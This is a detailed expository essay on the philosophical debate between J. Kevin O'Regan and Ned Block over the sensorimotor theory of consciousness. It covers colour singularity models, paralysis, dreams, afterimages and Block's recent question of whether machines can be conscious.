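# The debate between J. Kevin O'Regan and Ned Block over the sensorimotor theory of consciousness

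## What O'Regan and Block each say an experience is

The sensorimotor theory of consciousness is meant to explain why experiences have the qualities they do, such as why red looks different from green and why seeing is so unlike hearing. The experimental psychologist J. Kevin O'Regan developed it with the philosopher Alva Noë. Ned Block, an American philosopher of mind, has argued against it in print since 2001.

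O'Regan and Block keep returning to the example of seeing red. They agree that when someone looks at a ripe tomato, light enters the eyes, cells in the visual parts of the brain respond, and the person has an experience with a particular quality. O'Regan holds that this quality is a set of laws about how the light reaching the eyes changes when the person shifts their gaze, turns the tomato over or carries it to the window. Red things change the light in typical ways, and to experience red is to be engaged with something that obeys those laws. Block holds that the quality belongs to the activity in the person's brain. In his view, the tomato and the movements normally cause that activity but are not part of the experience.

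The argument has gone through four rounds. In 2001 O'Regan and Noë set out the theory in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, published in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. Block criticized the theory as behaviorist in a commentary, "Behaviorism Revisited", and O'Regan and Noë replied. In 2005 Block reviewed Noë's book *Action in Perception*, which defends a closely related view that O'Regan does not fully share. In 2007 O'Regan and the philosopher Erik Myin wrote one of 32 commentaries on Block's long paper about consciousness and cognitive access, and Block answered. The fullest round came in 2012, when the *Review of Philosophy and Psychology* printed a discussion of O'Regan's 2011 book *Why Red Doesn't Sound Like a Bell*, with six posts by Block and a reply from O'Regan to each.

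### The laws of seeing and hearing

O'Regan and Noë first objected to explanations of experience that appeal only to the brain. Even if neuroscientists found a rhythm of firing in the visual cortex that always accompanied conscious seeing, one could still ask why that rhythm should come with any experience, and why with this one. Philosophers call this the explanatory gap. O'Regan and Noë also found nothing in nerve impulses themselves, or in their place in the cortex, that would make some of them visual and others auditory.

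They compare the brain to engineers steering a remote-controlled submarine around the wreck of the Titanic. A sea monster has mixed up the cables, so the labels on the dials and levers no longer mean anything. The engineers can still work out which lights belong to sensors on the hull and which to sensors on the robot arms by pressing a button and watching which readings change and how. On this view, the senses differ from one another in the pattern of change that movement brings.

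Such a pattern is a sensorimotor law (O'Regan and Noë write "sensorimotor contingency"), a regularity in how sensory input changes when the perceiver or the object moves. In sight, the image shifts across the curved retina and distorts when the eyes turn. It expands as the perceiver walks forward, contracts as they walk backward, and disappears when they blink. Blinking doesn't affect hearing, but turning the head changes the delay between a sound reaching one ear and the other, and walking towards the source makes the sound louder while hardly changing its frequency. Touch follows different laws, since a hand can close around a cup without having a point of view on it, and the cup feels the same in the dark.

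Other laws concern particular properties of objects. When the eye moves along a straight line, the same receptors stay active because every stretch of the line is alike. This would be true even if the optic nerve were scrambled or the retina badly warped. A brain could therefore detect straightness from what happens during movement, without having a straight picture inside it. The theory is most persuasive here, because the law depends on the line and the movement, not on the code the neurons use.

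O'Regan holds that the laws *are* the quality, and that there is no separate look of red that they help the brain produce. A cautious reader could accept the laws as an account of how the brain sorts its inputs without accepting this stronger claim.

### Squeezing a sponge

To make this believable, O'Regan relies on the example of a sponge's softness, which he credits to Myin. To feel that a sponge is soft is to press it and have it yield. Nobody supposes that the softness is in the fingertips at an instant, or that some brain area produces it.

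In 2012 O'Regan described what happens when a person feels softness by pressing on something. The brain activates the muscles, the fingers press, and the input from the skin changes. The brain detects that the relation between pressing and input is one it has met before, which the person has classed as "soft". O'Regan calls a brain in this condition "tuned". A brain can be tuned to softness even while nothing moves. At the far end of a squeeze, the fingers are still and the pressure has almost gone, but the law of squishing still applies. The person is never aware of the law itself, only of the category, and so knows that they are feeling softness, by touch, now.

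O'Regan, Myin and Noë (2005) had earlier made the same point about stillness in *Sensory consciousness explained (better) in terms of 'corporality' and 'alerting capacity'*, using the feel of driving a Porsche. In their example, a driver who briefly shuts their eyes and lifts their hands and feet from the controls gets very little input but still has the feel of driving, because they are relying on what would happen if they touched the wheel or the accelerator.

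O'Regan acknowledges that his account of the sponge is a definition, not a discovery. The brain enables the squeezing, and "feeling softness" is our name for the squeezing. Much of the theory's appeal is that if nothing generates the feel, nobody has to explain how neurons generate it. But because the account is a definition, evidence alone cannot establish the theory. Readers also have to accept the definition, for softness and then for every other feel.

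### Why sensing feels like something and thinking does not

Sensorimotor laws might explain how seeing red differs from seeing green without explaining why seeing red has a sensory feel and thinking about red does not. O'Regan answers that real sensory contact has objective features that thought lacks. He and his colleagues explain two of these features using the example of a grandmother.

When you look at a friend, the slightest movement of your eyes or head changes the incoming signal, whereas moving doesn't alter your memory of her. O'Regan calls this dependence on the body bodiliness ("corporality" in the 2005 paper). If her glasses suddenly vanished while you were looking at her, the change would trigger motion detectors early in your visual system and your eyes would jump to the spot. If you forgot what her glasses looked like, nothing would alert you, and you might not find out for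 years. O'Regan calls the power of sudden changes to seize attention grabbiness ("alerting capacity"). He later added insubordinateness, meaning that sensory input is never wholly under the perceiver's control, whereas a person can call up or dismiss a thought.

O'Regan claims that people are talking about these marks when they say there is "something it is like" to see. If so, a scientist with a voltmeter could measure how much sensory input changes when the body moves, or how strongly sudden changes provoke an orienting response, and the amounts ought to track how much feel people report. O'Regan and colleagues rank driving a Porsche between seeing and thinking in how much feel it has, since only a few movements, such as pressing the accelerator, affect what the car does. They support this ordering by saying that it fits how people talk, which is weaker evidence than a measurement. Someone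 who accepts the ordering can still ask why input with these marks should feel like anything. O'Regan would reply, as he did about the sponge, that having these marks is what "feeling like something" means.

O'Regan holds that consciousness requires more than experience. His example is a driver, deep in conversation with a passenger, who stops at a red light without noticing it. The driver has cognitive access to the red in one respect, because in braking he makes use of the fact that the laws of red currently apply. But he lacks access to the fact that he is doing so. O'Regan defines a conscious experience as one in which the person has access and also has access to their having it. He is willing to say that the driver experienced the red light, but not that the driver was conscious of it.

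### A law for red

Softness is an easy case for the sensorimotor theory. Block observed in 2012 that a dictionary defines "soft" as yielding to pressure, so it is unsurprising that feeling softness involves pressing. Red has no obvious corresponding activity. O'Regan conceded that colour is harder and cited a mathematical model as his first step toward explaining it.

Philipona and O'Regan (2006), in *Color naming, unique hues, and hue cancellation predicted from singularities*, looked for the law in what surfaces do to light. The retina has three kinds of cone, most sensitive to long, middle and short wavelengths, so any light produces three numbers. Let **e** be the three numbers that a light would produce if it went straight into the eye, and **r** the three numbers after the same light has bounced off a given surface. Both change when the surface goes from sun to shade. For each surface,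 though, one fixed 3 × 3 matrix *A* links them almost perfectly across natural daylights:

**r** = *A* **e**

Linear regression gives the matrix and leaves at most about 1.5 per cent of the variance unexplained. The fit is this good partly because daylight spectra are close to mixtures of three basic curves, and for exact mixtures of three curves the relation follows from algebra.

A grey surface that reflects half the light at every wavelength multiplies all three numbers by 0.5, so its matrix has three eigenvalues of 0.5. Eigenvalues are the factors by which a matrix stretches or shrinks signals along its own special directions. A hypothetical surface might instead have eigenvalues of 0.6, 0.02 and 0.01. Its matrix nearly flattens two of the three directions, so the reflected signal varies almost entirely along a single line, however the incoming light varies. A matrix is singular when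 at least one eigenvalue is zero, so this one is nearly singular. Philipona and O'Regan calculate their index of singularity by ordering the eigenvalues from largest to smallest, dividing the first by the second and the second by the third, and keeping the larger ratio. The index is 1 for the grey surface and 30 for the hypothetical one.

They then compared the index with the World Color Survey, in which speakers from 110 non-industrialised societies picked the best example of each of their colour words from 330 standard Munsell chips. The most singular chips lay close to the reds, yellows, greens and blues that speakers picked most often, and to the "unique hues", such as the red that looks neither yellowish nor bluish.

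Kent Johnson and Wayne Wright, in *Reply to Philipona and O'Regan*, called the index mathematically and empirically faulty and complained that the comparison with the survey lacked necessary quantitative analysis. Philipona and O'Regan (2008) responded in *Reply to Johnson and Wright*. O'Regan's own laboratory later quantified the match. In *What determines the relationship between color naming, unique hues, and sensory singularities*, Witzel, Cinotti and O'Regan (2015) correlated singularity with the survey choices over the 320 coloured chips and found r = 0.64, meaning that singularity accounted for 41 per cent of the variance.

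They also tried to break the result by changing one ingredient at a time:

| What they changed | Variance in colour choices that singularity explains |
|---|---|
| Nothing (daylight, human cones, most saturated chips) | 41% |
| Fluorescent light | 40% |
| Randomly generated lights | 32% |
| Single-wavelength lights across the spectrum | 34% |
| Chips with saturation capped at a moderate level | 2% |

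The pattern also mostly remained when artificial sensors of quite different shapes replaced human cones, provided that the sensors together covered the whole visible spectrum. It depended on the surfaces. Munsell chips reach higher saturation in some hues than in others, and the singular chips tend to be the saturated ones. Statistical control for saturation still left 29 per cent, but with the capped chips the match with the survey nearly disappeared. Witzel and colleagues point out that nobody would choose a washed-out chip as the best red, so the survey may be the wrong comparison for those chips. That explanation does not apply to the unique hues, which depend on hue alone, and the peaks missed those as well. However, the 2006 paper had found peaks near the unique hues when it compared colours of equal purity, a physical measure of how close a light is to a single wavelength. Witzel (2019),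 in *Red yellow green and blue are not particularly colorful*, found that the colours people choose as prototypes across very different languages are strongly related to differences in saturation within the chip sets. Some of the original agreement may therefore come from the chips.

Even if the model fully succeeded, it would not be a law of red in the sense the theory needs. Red, green and blue chips all score high on the index, so the index may help to explain why some colours seem basic, but only the full matrices could show what makes red differ from green. The calculation also contains no movement. Witzel and colleagues connect it to movement by noting that fast changes of light mostly happen when an observer tilts an object or carries it out of the shade. This is reasonable, but the matrix would be the same if a cloud changed the light. O'Regan calls the model a first step. Block wanted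 much more in 2012, when he asked for a single law that covers red things seen, imagined and dreamed.

### Block's alternative

Block (1995) argued in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* that people use the word "consciousness" for different things. Phenomenal consciousness is experience itself, what it is like to be in a state. He thinks one can only point to it with synonyms and examples. A state has access consciousness, or cognitive access, when its content is ready for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. He does not treat speech as necessary, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees can have access consciousness.

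Block offers cases in which phenomenal consciousness and access consciousness occur separately. In one, you are absorbed in conversation, and at noon you realise that a pneumatic drill outside has been making a deafening noise for some time. According to Block, you were phenomenally conscious of the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. To illustrate access without phenomenal consciousness, he imagines a "superblindsighter". People with ordinary blindsight have damage to the primary visual cortex and say they see nothing in part of the visual field, yet when prompted they guess well about what is there. The superblindsighter needs no prompting. The knowledge that there is an X on his blind side pops into his head, with no visual experience of it. Block knows of no such patient and claims only that the case makes sense.

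The drill and the absent-minded driver are nearly the same example, and some of the disagreement over them is about words. O'Regan reserves "conscious" for experiences with the second tier of access, while Block applies it to the unnoticed noise. Their substantive disagreement is about what the unnoticed experience consists of. Block denies that phenomenal properties are cognitive or functional, which rules out defining them by what a state enables a person to do. He looks for their basis in the brain, and in 2012 named V4 and V8, two areas of the visual cortex, as the probable basis of colour experience. He does not claim to know why activity there should be like seeing red, and he thinks nobody yet has the concepts to explain it.

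O'Regan and Block both give the brain and movement a role in experience, but they disagree about which constitutes it and which merely causes it. O'Regan thinks an experience is something a person does, much as a handshake is the clasping of two hands. Nerves and muscles make the handshake possible, but nobody would look for it in the brain. Block thinks an experience is a state of the brain that movement can help cause, much as a bad oyster can cause a fever, which is a condition of the patient.

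This is why ordinary findings do little to settle their disagreement. O'Regan and Block can both accept and explain that eye movements alter what we see, and that damage to the visual cortex can stop a person seeing colour. More useful evidence comes from cases where the brain activity occurs without the interaction with the world, as seems to happen in paralysis and in dreams.

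## The laptop and the paralysed person

Paralysis entered the debate in its first round. Block, in *Behaviorism Revisited*, described a person with two disabilities. Damage to their eyes leaves them able to distinguish only a few shades of light and dark, and they are so nearly paralysed that they can do little more than blink. Hardly anything this person does alters what reaches their eyes. Block's argument, step by step, is this:

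1. O'Regan and Noë hold that sensorimotor laws constitute the quality of an experience. These laws are relations between input and output, that is, between what reaches the senses and what the body does.
2. If so, any two systems that share the laws have the same experience.
3. Very few visual laws apply to the nearly blind, nearly paralysed person.
4. A programmer could write those laws down and put them into an ordinary laptop.
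5. The laptop would then have the same visual experience as the person.
6. But the person has some visual experience and the laptop has none, so the theory is false.

Block suggested that readers can get a rough idea of the person's vision by cutting a ping-pong ball in half and putting one half over each eye. He judged the result to be as vivid as ordinary seeing, though it carries much less information. This is awkward for O'Regan, who ties the amount of feel to bodiliness and grabbiness and should therefore expect a faint experience where movement changes little. But the demonstration simulates only the blindness and not the paralysis, because someone wearing the half-balls can still turn towards a window and see everything brighten.

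Block called the theory a form of behaviorism, the doctrine that two systems are mentally the same if and only if they have the same capacities and dispositions to turn input into output. He thought the computer had refuted behaviorism. Suppose two machines solve arithmetic problems written in decimal. One calculates in decimal, while the other translates each problem into binary, calculates, and translates the answer back. An engineer adds delays so that both take equally long. Nobody could then tell the machines apart by their answers, even though they calculate differently. If thinking is a kind of computing, two systems can behave identically and think differently. O'Regan and Noë were writing about sensory experience, not thought, but Block saw the same problem in their theory. One system might turn input into output through genuine experience, and another through a simple calculation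 with no experience.

### What mastery adds

Block attributed this view only to "a major strand" of O'Regan and Noë's paper and invited them to disown it. They did so in *Acting out our sensory experience*, replying that the laws alone do not make an experience. The perceiver must have mastered the laws and be exercising that mastery, which is practical know-how, like knowing how to ride a bicycle without being able to describe it. They found it difficult to see how a machine without a body could have such know-how. The laptop also lacks thought and attention. The paralysed person has other senses and feels the heat as a glowing object comes closer, so even their dim visual input comes with other sensory input.

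Some of these differences help O'Regan and Noë more than others. Suppose someone fits the laptop with a light sensor and a shutter, and it learns by trial and error what closing the shutter does. It now has a body of sorts and some familiarity with a law much like the law of blinking. Few people would say it sees, and O'Regan and Noë needn't say so either, because it still cannot think or attend. But then their reply depends mostly on thought and attention. They can accept this by saying that the laws determine what an experience is like, while thought and attention determine whether anyone has it. That position is coherent, but it concedes Block's point that the laws are not enough for experience.

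They also offered a counterexample to step 2. One person has just put on goggles that reverse the visual field, and another has worn them long enough to adapt. The same laws apply to both, since turning the head shifts the image in the same unusual way. According to O'Regan and Noë, the two people still have different experiences, because only the second has mastered the laws.

The two wearers share the laws linking movement to input but differ in their dispositions to respond to input. The newcomer reaches to the wrong side for a cup, while the adapted wearer picks it up. A behaviorist could therefore tell them apart without mentioning anything inside their heads. The goggles example distinguishes O'Regan and Noë's position from the view that the laws are sufficient, but not yet from behaviorism.

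It is also uncertain whether the wearers' visual experiences differ in the way the example needs. In *Putting the Brakes on Enactive Perception*, a critique of Noë's book, the philosopher Jesse Prinz (2006) suggested that adapted wearers still see everything reversed but become quick at reaching the other way. He pointed out that people learn to comb their hair in a mirror, yet the reflection still looks as if it is in front of them. He also cited brain studies of adaptation to prisms that located the crucial changes in the cerebellum and parietal cortex rather than visual cortex. New wearers do see distortions when they move, which Prinz attributed to failed visual predictions. It is unclear from wearers' own reports whether the image ever turns back. If it doesn't, much of the difference between the two wearers lies in what they can do, and the counterexample is much weaker.

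O'Regan and Noë had a better answer to the charge of behaviorism, which was that the brain must sort the laws into categories and use the one that currently applies. This does bring back inner states. They even accepted Block's remark that experience mediates between input and output. But Block thought that input causes an experience, which in turn causes behavior, whereas they thought that the experience is the skilful activity, consisting of behavior and stimulation together.

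So the amended theory is not behaviorism. It is closer to functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever does a certain job within a system. That will not satisfy Block, who denies that any such job defines experience. O'Regan and Noë described the brain's sorting and using of laws as something an expert system or AI device might do, so a programmer could put that part of mastery into a laptop. This left them relying on the body and on a richer mental life than any laptop had in 2001.

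O'Regan and Noë's reply also contains a slip. Block had ascribed two claims to them: that systems that share the laws share experience, and that systems that share experience share the laws. He argued only against the first. O'Regan and Noë rejected that claim and said that its converse "seems right", but they restated the converse as "Same knowledge of sensorimotor contingencies, then same experience". This is a repaired version of the first claim, with knowledge of the laws in place of the laws, rather than the converse Block had described.

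The debate therefore left open whether people who share an experience must also share sensorimotor laws. The goggles make this question pressing because, if adaptation makes the world look normal again, an adapted wearer and a person without goggles have the same visual experience under different laws. O'Regan and Noë could reply that the laws are the same at a coarser level of description, since they allow for such levels elsewhere, but they would then have to explain which level counts and why.

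### Seeing without moving

A paralysed person has a body but cannot use it, which makes paralysis a harder test of mastery than the laptop. Block wrote that people who are temporarily completely paralysed often report normal experience from that period, though he cited no study. O'Regan and Noë agreed that paralysed people can see. They said that experience requires knowledge of how movement *would* change the input, and denied having claimed that it requires action. On their account, an organism learns the laws of each sense as it develops. When input later arrives through the auditory nerve, the organism implicitly assumes that moving would have the usual effects, so it hears even while perfectly still.

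This answer covers people who lose movement as adults, including surgical patients who wake while a drug is blocking their muscles. Such drugs act where nerves meet muscles and don't erase what the brain has learned. If these patients see normally, that is evidence against the view that seeing is moving, but not against the view that seeing is knowing what movement would do.

O'Regan and Noë answered the charge of behaviorism by writing that skilful activity is the experience, but they answered the objection from paralysis by writing that potential movement is enough. This is a problem because a paralysed patient staring at the ceiling has the sensorimotor knowledge but is not engaged in the activity. The patient can still shift attention, and O'Regan and Noë were willing to count such shifts as a kind of action. But they also insisted that the sensory quality of experience comes partly from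 the way bodily movements change the input, and the patient is making no bodily movements.

O'Regan and Noë's answer also required that the paralysed person had at some earlier time had "some kind of control over her visual input". Someone born unable to move at all, including their eyes and eyelids, would never have had such control, so O'Regan and Noë would apparently have to conclude that this person cannot see. It is hard to imagine how to test this, because such a person could not tell anyone what they saw.

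Prinz cited a less extreme case. Rivière and Lécuyer (2002) found that infants with muscle atrophy had no deficit in their visual understanding of space, even though the condition had kept them from moving early in life. This is good evidence that children don't need to crawl and reach to see spatial layout. It is weaker evidence against O'Regan and Noë, because infants who can look around already control some of their visual input, and only those whose eyes were also paralysed would fail to meet O'Regan and Noë's requirement.

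Noë had relied on an experiment with kittens that Held and Hein published in 1963. They raised two kittens in darkness except for a couple of hours a day in a lit room. There, one kitten walked about while the other hung in a cradle harnessed to the first, so that it travelled through the room without controlling where it went. When released, the first kitten had normal visual abilities, but the second could not use sight to guide its paws and took no notice of a visual cliff, an apparent drop in the floor.

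Noë took this to show that seeing involves understanding movement. Prinz replied that the second kitten could evidently see, since it walked around and responded to objects, if clumsily, and that it only lacked practice in using what it saw to guide its legs. He added that such kittens recovered quickly and that nobody had replicated the study. His reading fits the results at least as well as Noë's, because the kitten failed only at acting on what it saw, and such failures do not show how the room looked to it.

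Prinz also listed adult conditions that damage movement and leave perception unimpaired, drawing on a neuroscience textbook:

| Condition | What it damages |
|---|---|
| Paralysis after spinal cord injury | The route from brain to muscles |
| Paralysis of the eye muscles | Eye movement, sometimes through damage to the brain structures that control it |
| Lou Gehrig's disease | Motor cortex, which wastes away |
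| Parietal damage | Centres that control action |
| Many cases of Broca's aphasia | Frontal areas presumed to contain mirror neurons, which respond to one's own actions and other people's |

O'Regan and Noë can easily accommodate a spinal injury, since the patient keeps all their knowledge of how movement changes sensory input. Damage to the brain's motor system is harder to accommodate. They can say that the knowledge is stored elsewhere, perhaps in visual areas as expectations about what will appear next. But Prinz argued that the visual system could learn such expectations from the sight of objects turning, without the motor system. If knowledge of sensorimotor laws can survive the loss of any part of the motor system, it is hard to say what makes it "motor".

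If an experimenter keeps an image perfectly still on the retina, it soon becomes invisible, which does link vision closely to movement. Prinz accepted the finding but noted that people see the image at first. He suggested that the visual system discards unchanging input to ignore specks and blood vessels in the eye. He compared this to a motion-sensitive lamp, which comes on only when something moves, although its brightness does not consist of movement. The comparison doesn't prove that vision works like the lamp, but the fading image fits both Prinz's explanation and the sensorimotor theory.

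### Robots and meat

O'Regan and Noë accepted that a machine could be conscious. They wrote that Block's laptop would probably be perceptually conscious if it had understanding and a body that worked somewhat like ours. They required a robot to know the sensorimotor laws and to use that knowledge in planning and acting. Its contact with the world also had to have bodiliness and grabbiness. They said there would then be something it is like for the robot to perceive, and that the robot would agree.

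The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio had challenged O'Regan and Noë with a robot that plays ping-pong, learns its own sensorimotor laws and uses them to win, but not by too many points. The robot seems to satisfy the theory yet experience nothing. They agreed that it experiences nothing, but denied that it satisfies the theory, because it has no intentions, concepts or language, and its sensorimotor mastery is crude compared with an animal's. They did not say how much more it would need to satisfy the theory.

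O'Regan sounded less demanding in a podcast for the Convergent Science Network, recorded just after his 2011 book came out. Asked whether the robot in the *Terminator* films would feel pain in a vat of burning oil, he said yes. He explained that nobody has to build feeling into a robot, because once it behaves in the way we call having a feel, it has one. As with the sponge, he accepted that this was a matter of definition. He compared it to how biologists stopped looking for a vital spirit and came to use "life" for certain ways of interacting with the environment, such as reproducing and metabolising. Taken by itself, his remark about the robot's behaviour is very close to the doctrine that he and Noë had disowned ten years earlier.

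In 2001 Block argued that input and output are not enough, because the process linking them matters. In "Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?" (*Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, 2026), he considers whether even the right computation is enough. He distinguishes roles from realisers. A role is a system's abstract organisation, including the computations it performs, and a realiser is whatever carries them out. Relays and switches can realise addition, and so can gears and pulleys. Computational functionalists hold that the right computations are necessary and sufficient for consciousness. Block's alternative, which *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) calls the "meat hypothesis", is that consciousness may also depend on the biological mechanisms underlying the computations.

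Block explained the idea in a January 2026 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll. A computer can implement the computations that describe freezing without anything turning to ice. Reasoning is arguably different, since a machine that implements the computations of reasoning may really be reasoning. Block thinks nobody knows whether consciousness is more like freezing or reasoning.

Block does not think the material itself matters, and he allows that neurons using different ions might serve as well if their mechanisms were similar. He considers one such mechanism, the brain's alternation between electrical signals within cells and chemical signals between them. He said that comb jellies, which had a purely electrical nervous system during at least one stage, did not lead to more complex animals, whereas the electrochemical line led to us. He called this a speculation and acknowledged that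 the evidence about early animals is still changing.

Block told Carroll that people judging whether an alien being is conscious have to extrapolate from themselves, either from their computations or from the mechanisms underneath. He gives each option a probability of 50 per cent. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) reports his further argument that introspection alone cannot decide between them. Emphasising computational roles strengthens the case for consciousness in AI, while emphasising the mechanisms that realise those roles strengthens the case for it in simpler animals.

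These even odds are compatible with Block's certainty about the laptop. Its program is trivial, so a computational functionalist could deny it experience as firmly as Block did. But O'Regan and Noë would say that the robot they described, with a body, thoughts and a thorough mastery of sensorimotor laws, has experience. Block would regard the question as open until someone knew whether the robot's mechanisms were of the right kind.

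Block cannot yet say what the right kind is. SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), a blog post about the paper, objects that any realiser also plays some lower-level functional role, so the dispute may only be about which level of function matters. According to the post, Block considers whether neural inhibition might make chemical signalling special, but admits that electrical synapses can inhibit too.

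O'Regan objects that no such mechanism would close the explanatory gap. He said in the podcast that the gap would remain even if scientists traced the feel of red to an extra nitrogen atom in a neurotransmitter. Block told Carroll that closing it would require a breakthrough, and that nobody can say in advance what form the explanation will take.

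## Dreams, mental images and the question of which laws count

A dreamer is more cut off from the world than a paralysed patient, who still receives light from the ceiling. Someone dreaming in a dark room receives almost no light and makes few movements, yet may see a red bus. Several commentators on the 2001 paper thought that such dreams refuted the theory.

Antti Revonsuo, a philosopher at the University of Turku, based his argument on REM sleep, a stage rich in vivid dreams. During REM sleep the brain blocks most sensory input and keeps nearly all the muscles slack, yet it is about as active as in waking life. Dreamers typically find themselves with a body, in a scene where things are happening. Revonsuo concluded that the brain alone contains everything immediately needed to produce such experiences. He added that people who go blind later in life still have occasional visual dreams,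 their only remaining chance to see colours or the face of someone they love.

O'Regan and Noë had discussed dreams in their original paper, but only as a supposed proof that the brain contains pictures. They answered that a dream can look like a picture without a picture in the head, just as seeing red requires no red neurons. The philosophers Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie called this answer "lame" because it addressed the wrong objection. Dreams are a problem for the theory because the activity that supposedly makes up the experience is missing, whether or not the brain contains pictures.

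O'Regan and Noë replied that dreamers, like people with paralysis, keep their knowledge of sensorimotor laws. They accepted that neural activity during a dream is enough to produce the dream experience, but they doubted Revonsuo's claim that dreams have the same form as waking experience. The dream researcher Stephen LaBerge had told them that the writing on a dreamed sign changes every time the dreamer looks at it. A dream has no outside object, such as a real sign, to keep the words the same between glances. They predicted that researchers would find systematic differences of this kind.

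The prediction is reasonable, but it doesn't favour their theory over Revonsuo's. A brain that generated a whole scene by itself might also struggle to produce the same line of text twice. Retaining knowledge of the sensorimotor laws also isn't enough to explain the dream, because a person in dreamless sleep knows the laws of red just as well as a person dreaming of a red bus. Something must activate that knowledge during the dream, and must activate knowledge of red rather than green.

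### What the dreamer supposes

O'Regan, Myin and Noë (2005), in *Skill, corporality and alerting capacity in an account of sensory consciousness*, tried to explain how dreams can have a sensory feel without sensory input. Dreams lack bodiliness and grabbiness, since there is no input to change when the dreamer moves or to grab the dreamer's attention. This is why people can test whether they are dreaming by flicking a light switch and seeing whether it has its normal effect. On the paper's account, though, a sensory feel only requires the person to be in the mental state they are usually in when the sensorimotor laws apply. Dreamers wrongly assume that moving their eyes would reveal more detail and that a sudden event would catch their attention. They also have low standards of evidence, so they can keep making this mistake however bizarre the dream becomes.

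O'Regan and colleagues treat mental images in much the same way. Someone who pictures an apple has implicit expectations about what they would see if they looked at it, but nothing in the world meets them.

On this account, a dream can seem richly detailed without the brain producing all the detail, because the brain only has to produce the assumption that more is available. That would also explain the unstable writing. But the account is better at explaining why a dream seems rich and real than why the dreamed bus looks red. A dreamer could equally assume that more detail was available on a green bus. So the dreamer must also suppose something specific to red, and O'Regan and colleagues did not say what.

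### Activity or knowledge

Block focused his 2012 attack on this gap. He distinguished two ideas in the sensorimotor theory. ACTIVITY is the idea that experience is something a person does, with active touch as the model for all the senses. COGNIZING is the idea that experience consists of knowledge or expectation, such as knowing what stimulation a movement would bring. O'Regan's 2011 book uses both. In it, the laws of activity determine the quality of an experience, whether or not the person is conscious of it, and cognitive access makes the experience conscious.

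Block argued that dreams undermine this division between ACTIVITY and COGNIZING. Dreamed red has a quality, but the dreamer isn't interacting with anything red, so ACTIVITY cannot explain that quality. O'Regan writes in his book that the dreamer "supposes" that the usual laws apply, which is COGNIZING. But COGNIZING was meant to explain only how a quality becomes conscious, not what the quality is.

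O'Regan conceded that his wording was ambiguous. He meant that the dreamer wrongly assumes that laws apply, not that the dreamer thinks about each law, since only the brain registers those. This separates what the dreamer assumes from what the brain registers, but the division of labour remains doubtful unless the brain can fix a quality by registering a law, without any interaction.

Block also thought that COGNIZING would fail even if O'Regan let it explain the qualities themselves. He argued that if the way of thinking about inputs and outputs involves no experience, a machine or an alien could think about human inputs and outputs without feeling anything. If it does involve experience, perhaps because the thought uses mental imagery, the explanation assumes what it was supposed to explain. O'Regan replied that a Martian might well think about the human laws of red, but its brain could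 not be tuned to them because its eyes and muscles would not support them. Given a device that made its senses obey roughly human laws, the Martian might begin to have experiences like ours. This reply answers the objection only if being tuned to a law differs from thinking about it.

Loughlin, in *Sensorimotor knowledge and the radical alternative*, describes a similar choice, using a distinction from the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro. The strong reading of the theory requires perceivers to be performing the relevant movements now, while the weak reading requires only that they once did so and still have the know-how. The strong reading conflicts with the evidence from paralysis, so the theory needs the weak one. But if a person needs to have moved only in the past, while learning, movement looks like a cause of experience rather than part of it. In 2005, Block made this objection to Noë's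 book. Loughlin recommends giving up the appeal to knowledge altogether.

In *Enactive Vision*, Myin and Degenaar defend the theory by treating dreams and mental images as "derivative" experiences. They argue that all perception draws on a history of interaction. For example, someone holding a bottle feels a whole bottle, although their fingers touch only parts of it, because they have handled bottles before. Dreams, on their account, depend more on this history and less on present interaction. This plausibly explains how people come to dream of bottles, but Block could accept it, because past interaction can shape an experience without being part of it, just as an old injury shapes a scar without being part of the scar.

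### Which laws fix a quality?

More generally, Block argued that O'Regan had to say which of the countless laws linking a person's movements to their sensory input determine what an experience is like. Block thought nobody could identify those laws without looking at the experience first, in which case the laws would not explain it.

He began with Emmert's law, which concerns afterimages. If you stare at a red rectangle for a minute or two and then look at white paper, you see a green rectangle. Move the paper away and the green rectangle seems to grow. The geometry is simple. The afterimage always covers the same angle of the visual field, and an object that covers a given angle has the width

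width = 2 × distance × tan(angle ÷ 2)

An afterimage 2° across therefore behaves very differently from a real patch of colour that starts out the same size:

| Distance of the paper | Afterimage | Real patch, 1.7 cm wide |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | Covers 2°, looks about 1.7 cm wide | Covers about 2° |
| 200 cm | Covers 2°, looks about 7 cm wide | Covers about 0.5° |

Block described this as something like the opposite of the law for real objects, although the afterimage and the real patch can look similar in colour. O'Regan answered that these unusual laws explain why an afterimage looks unusual. An afterimage excites the colour receptors much as a real surface does, and when the eyes move, the input changes as if they were following a moving surface, so the person sees a coloured patch that moves with their eyes. It also reacts strangely to blinks and changes of lighting and, unlike an ordinary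 surface, it fades.

O'Regan has the stronger argument in this exchange. A real object that kept covering 2° while moving away would have to be growing, and that is how the afterimage looks. The visual system seems to be applying its normal rule about size and distance to an abnormal input. But the example doesn't help him with mental images, because afterimages depend on what has happened in the retina, whereas a person can picture a red rectangle with no particular input. Block pointed this out in his next post, though he had introduced Emmert's law as an example of how imagery differs from perception. His remark about dreams was more relevant. He wrote that in his own dreams, turning his head is as likely to reveal a different object as another side of the same one.

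His next case came from an experiment by Mel Goodale and Kelly Murphy (1997). They placed five rectangular blocks at positions from 5° to 70° away from the line of sight and measured the gap between thumb and forefinger as people reached for them. By Block's account, the grip was about as accurate at 70° as at 5°, while conscious discrimination was roughly ten times worse at 70°. He concluded that some laws guide the hand without contributing to what the person sees, and that O'Regan could know to leave them out only by appealing to conscious experience.

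O'Regan refused to exclude laws involving bodily action. He wrote that being able to grasp things at the edge of vision is part of what peripheral vision is like, as is being able to walk through a doorway without banging your elbows. He counted every law that the brain is tuned to and that affects behaviour.

That rule answers Block's question without mentioning experience, which Block had said could not be done. But it counts too many laws. The signals from the balance organs of the inner ear change lawfully as the head moves, and the body adjusts its posture in response. O'Regan and colleagues said in 2005 that this process has no sensory feel, because it does not seize attention. O'Regan can keep both the rule and this claim by saying that the balance laws determine a quality that lacks sensory presence. But it is hard to know what such a quality would be, or how anyone could check that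 it was there.

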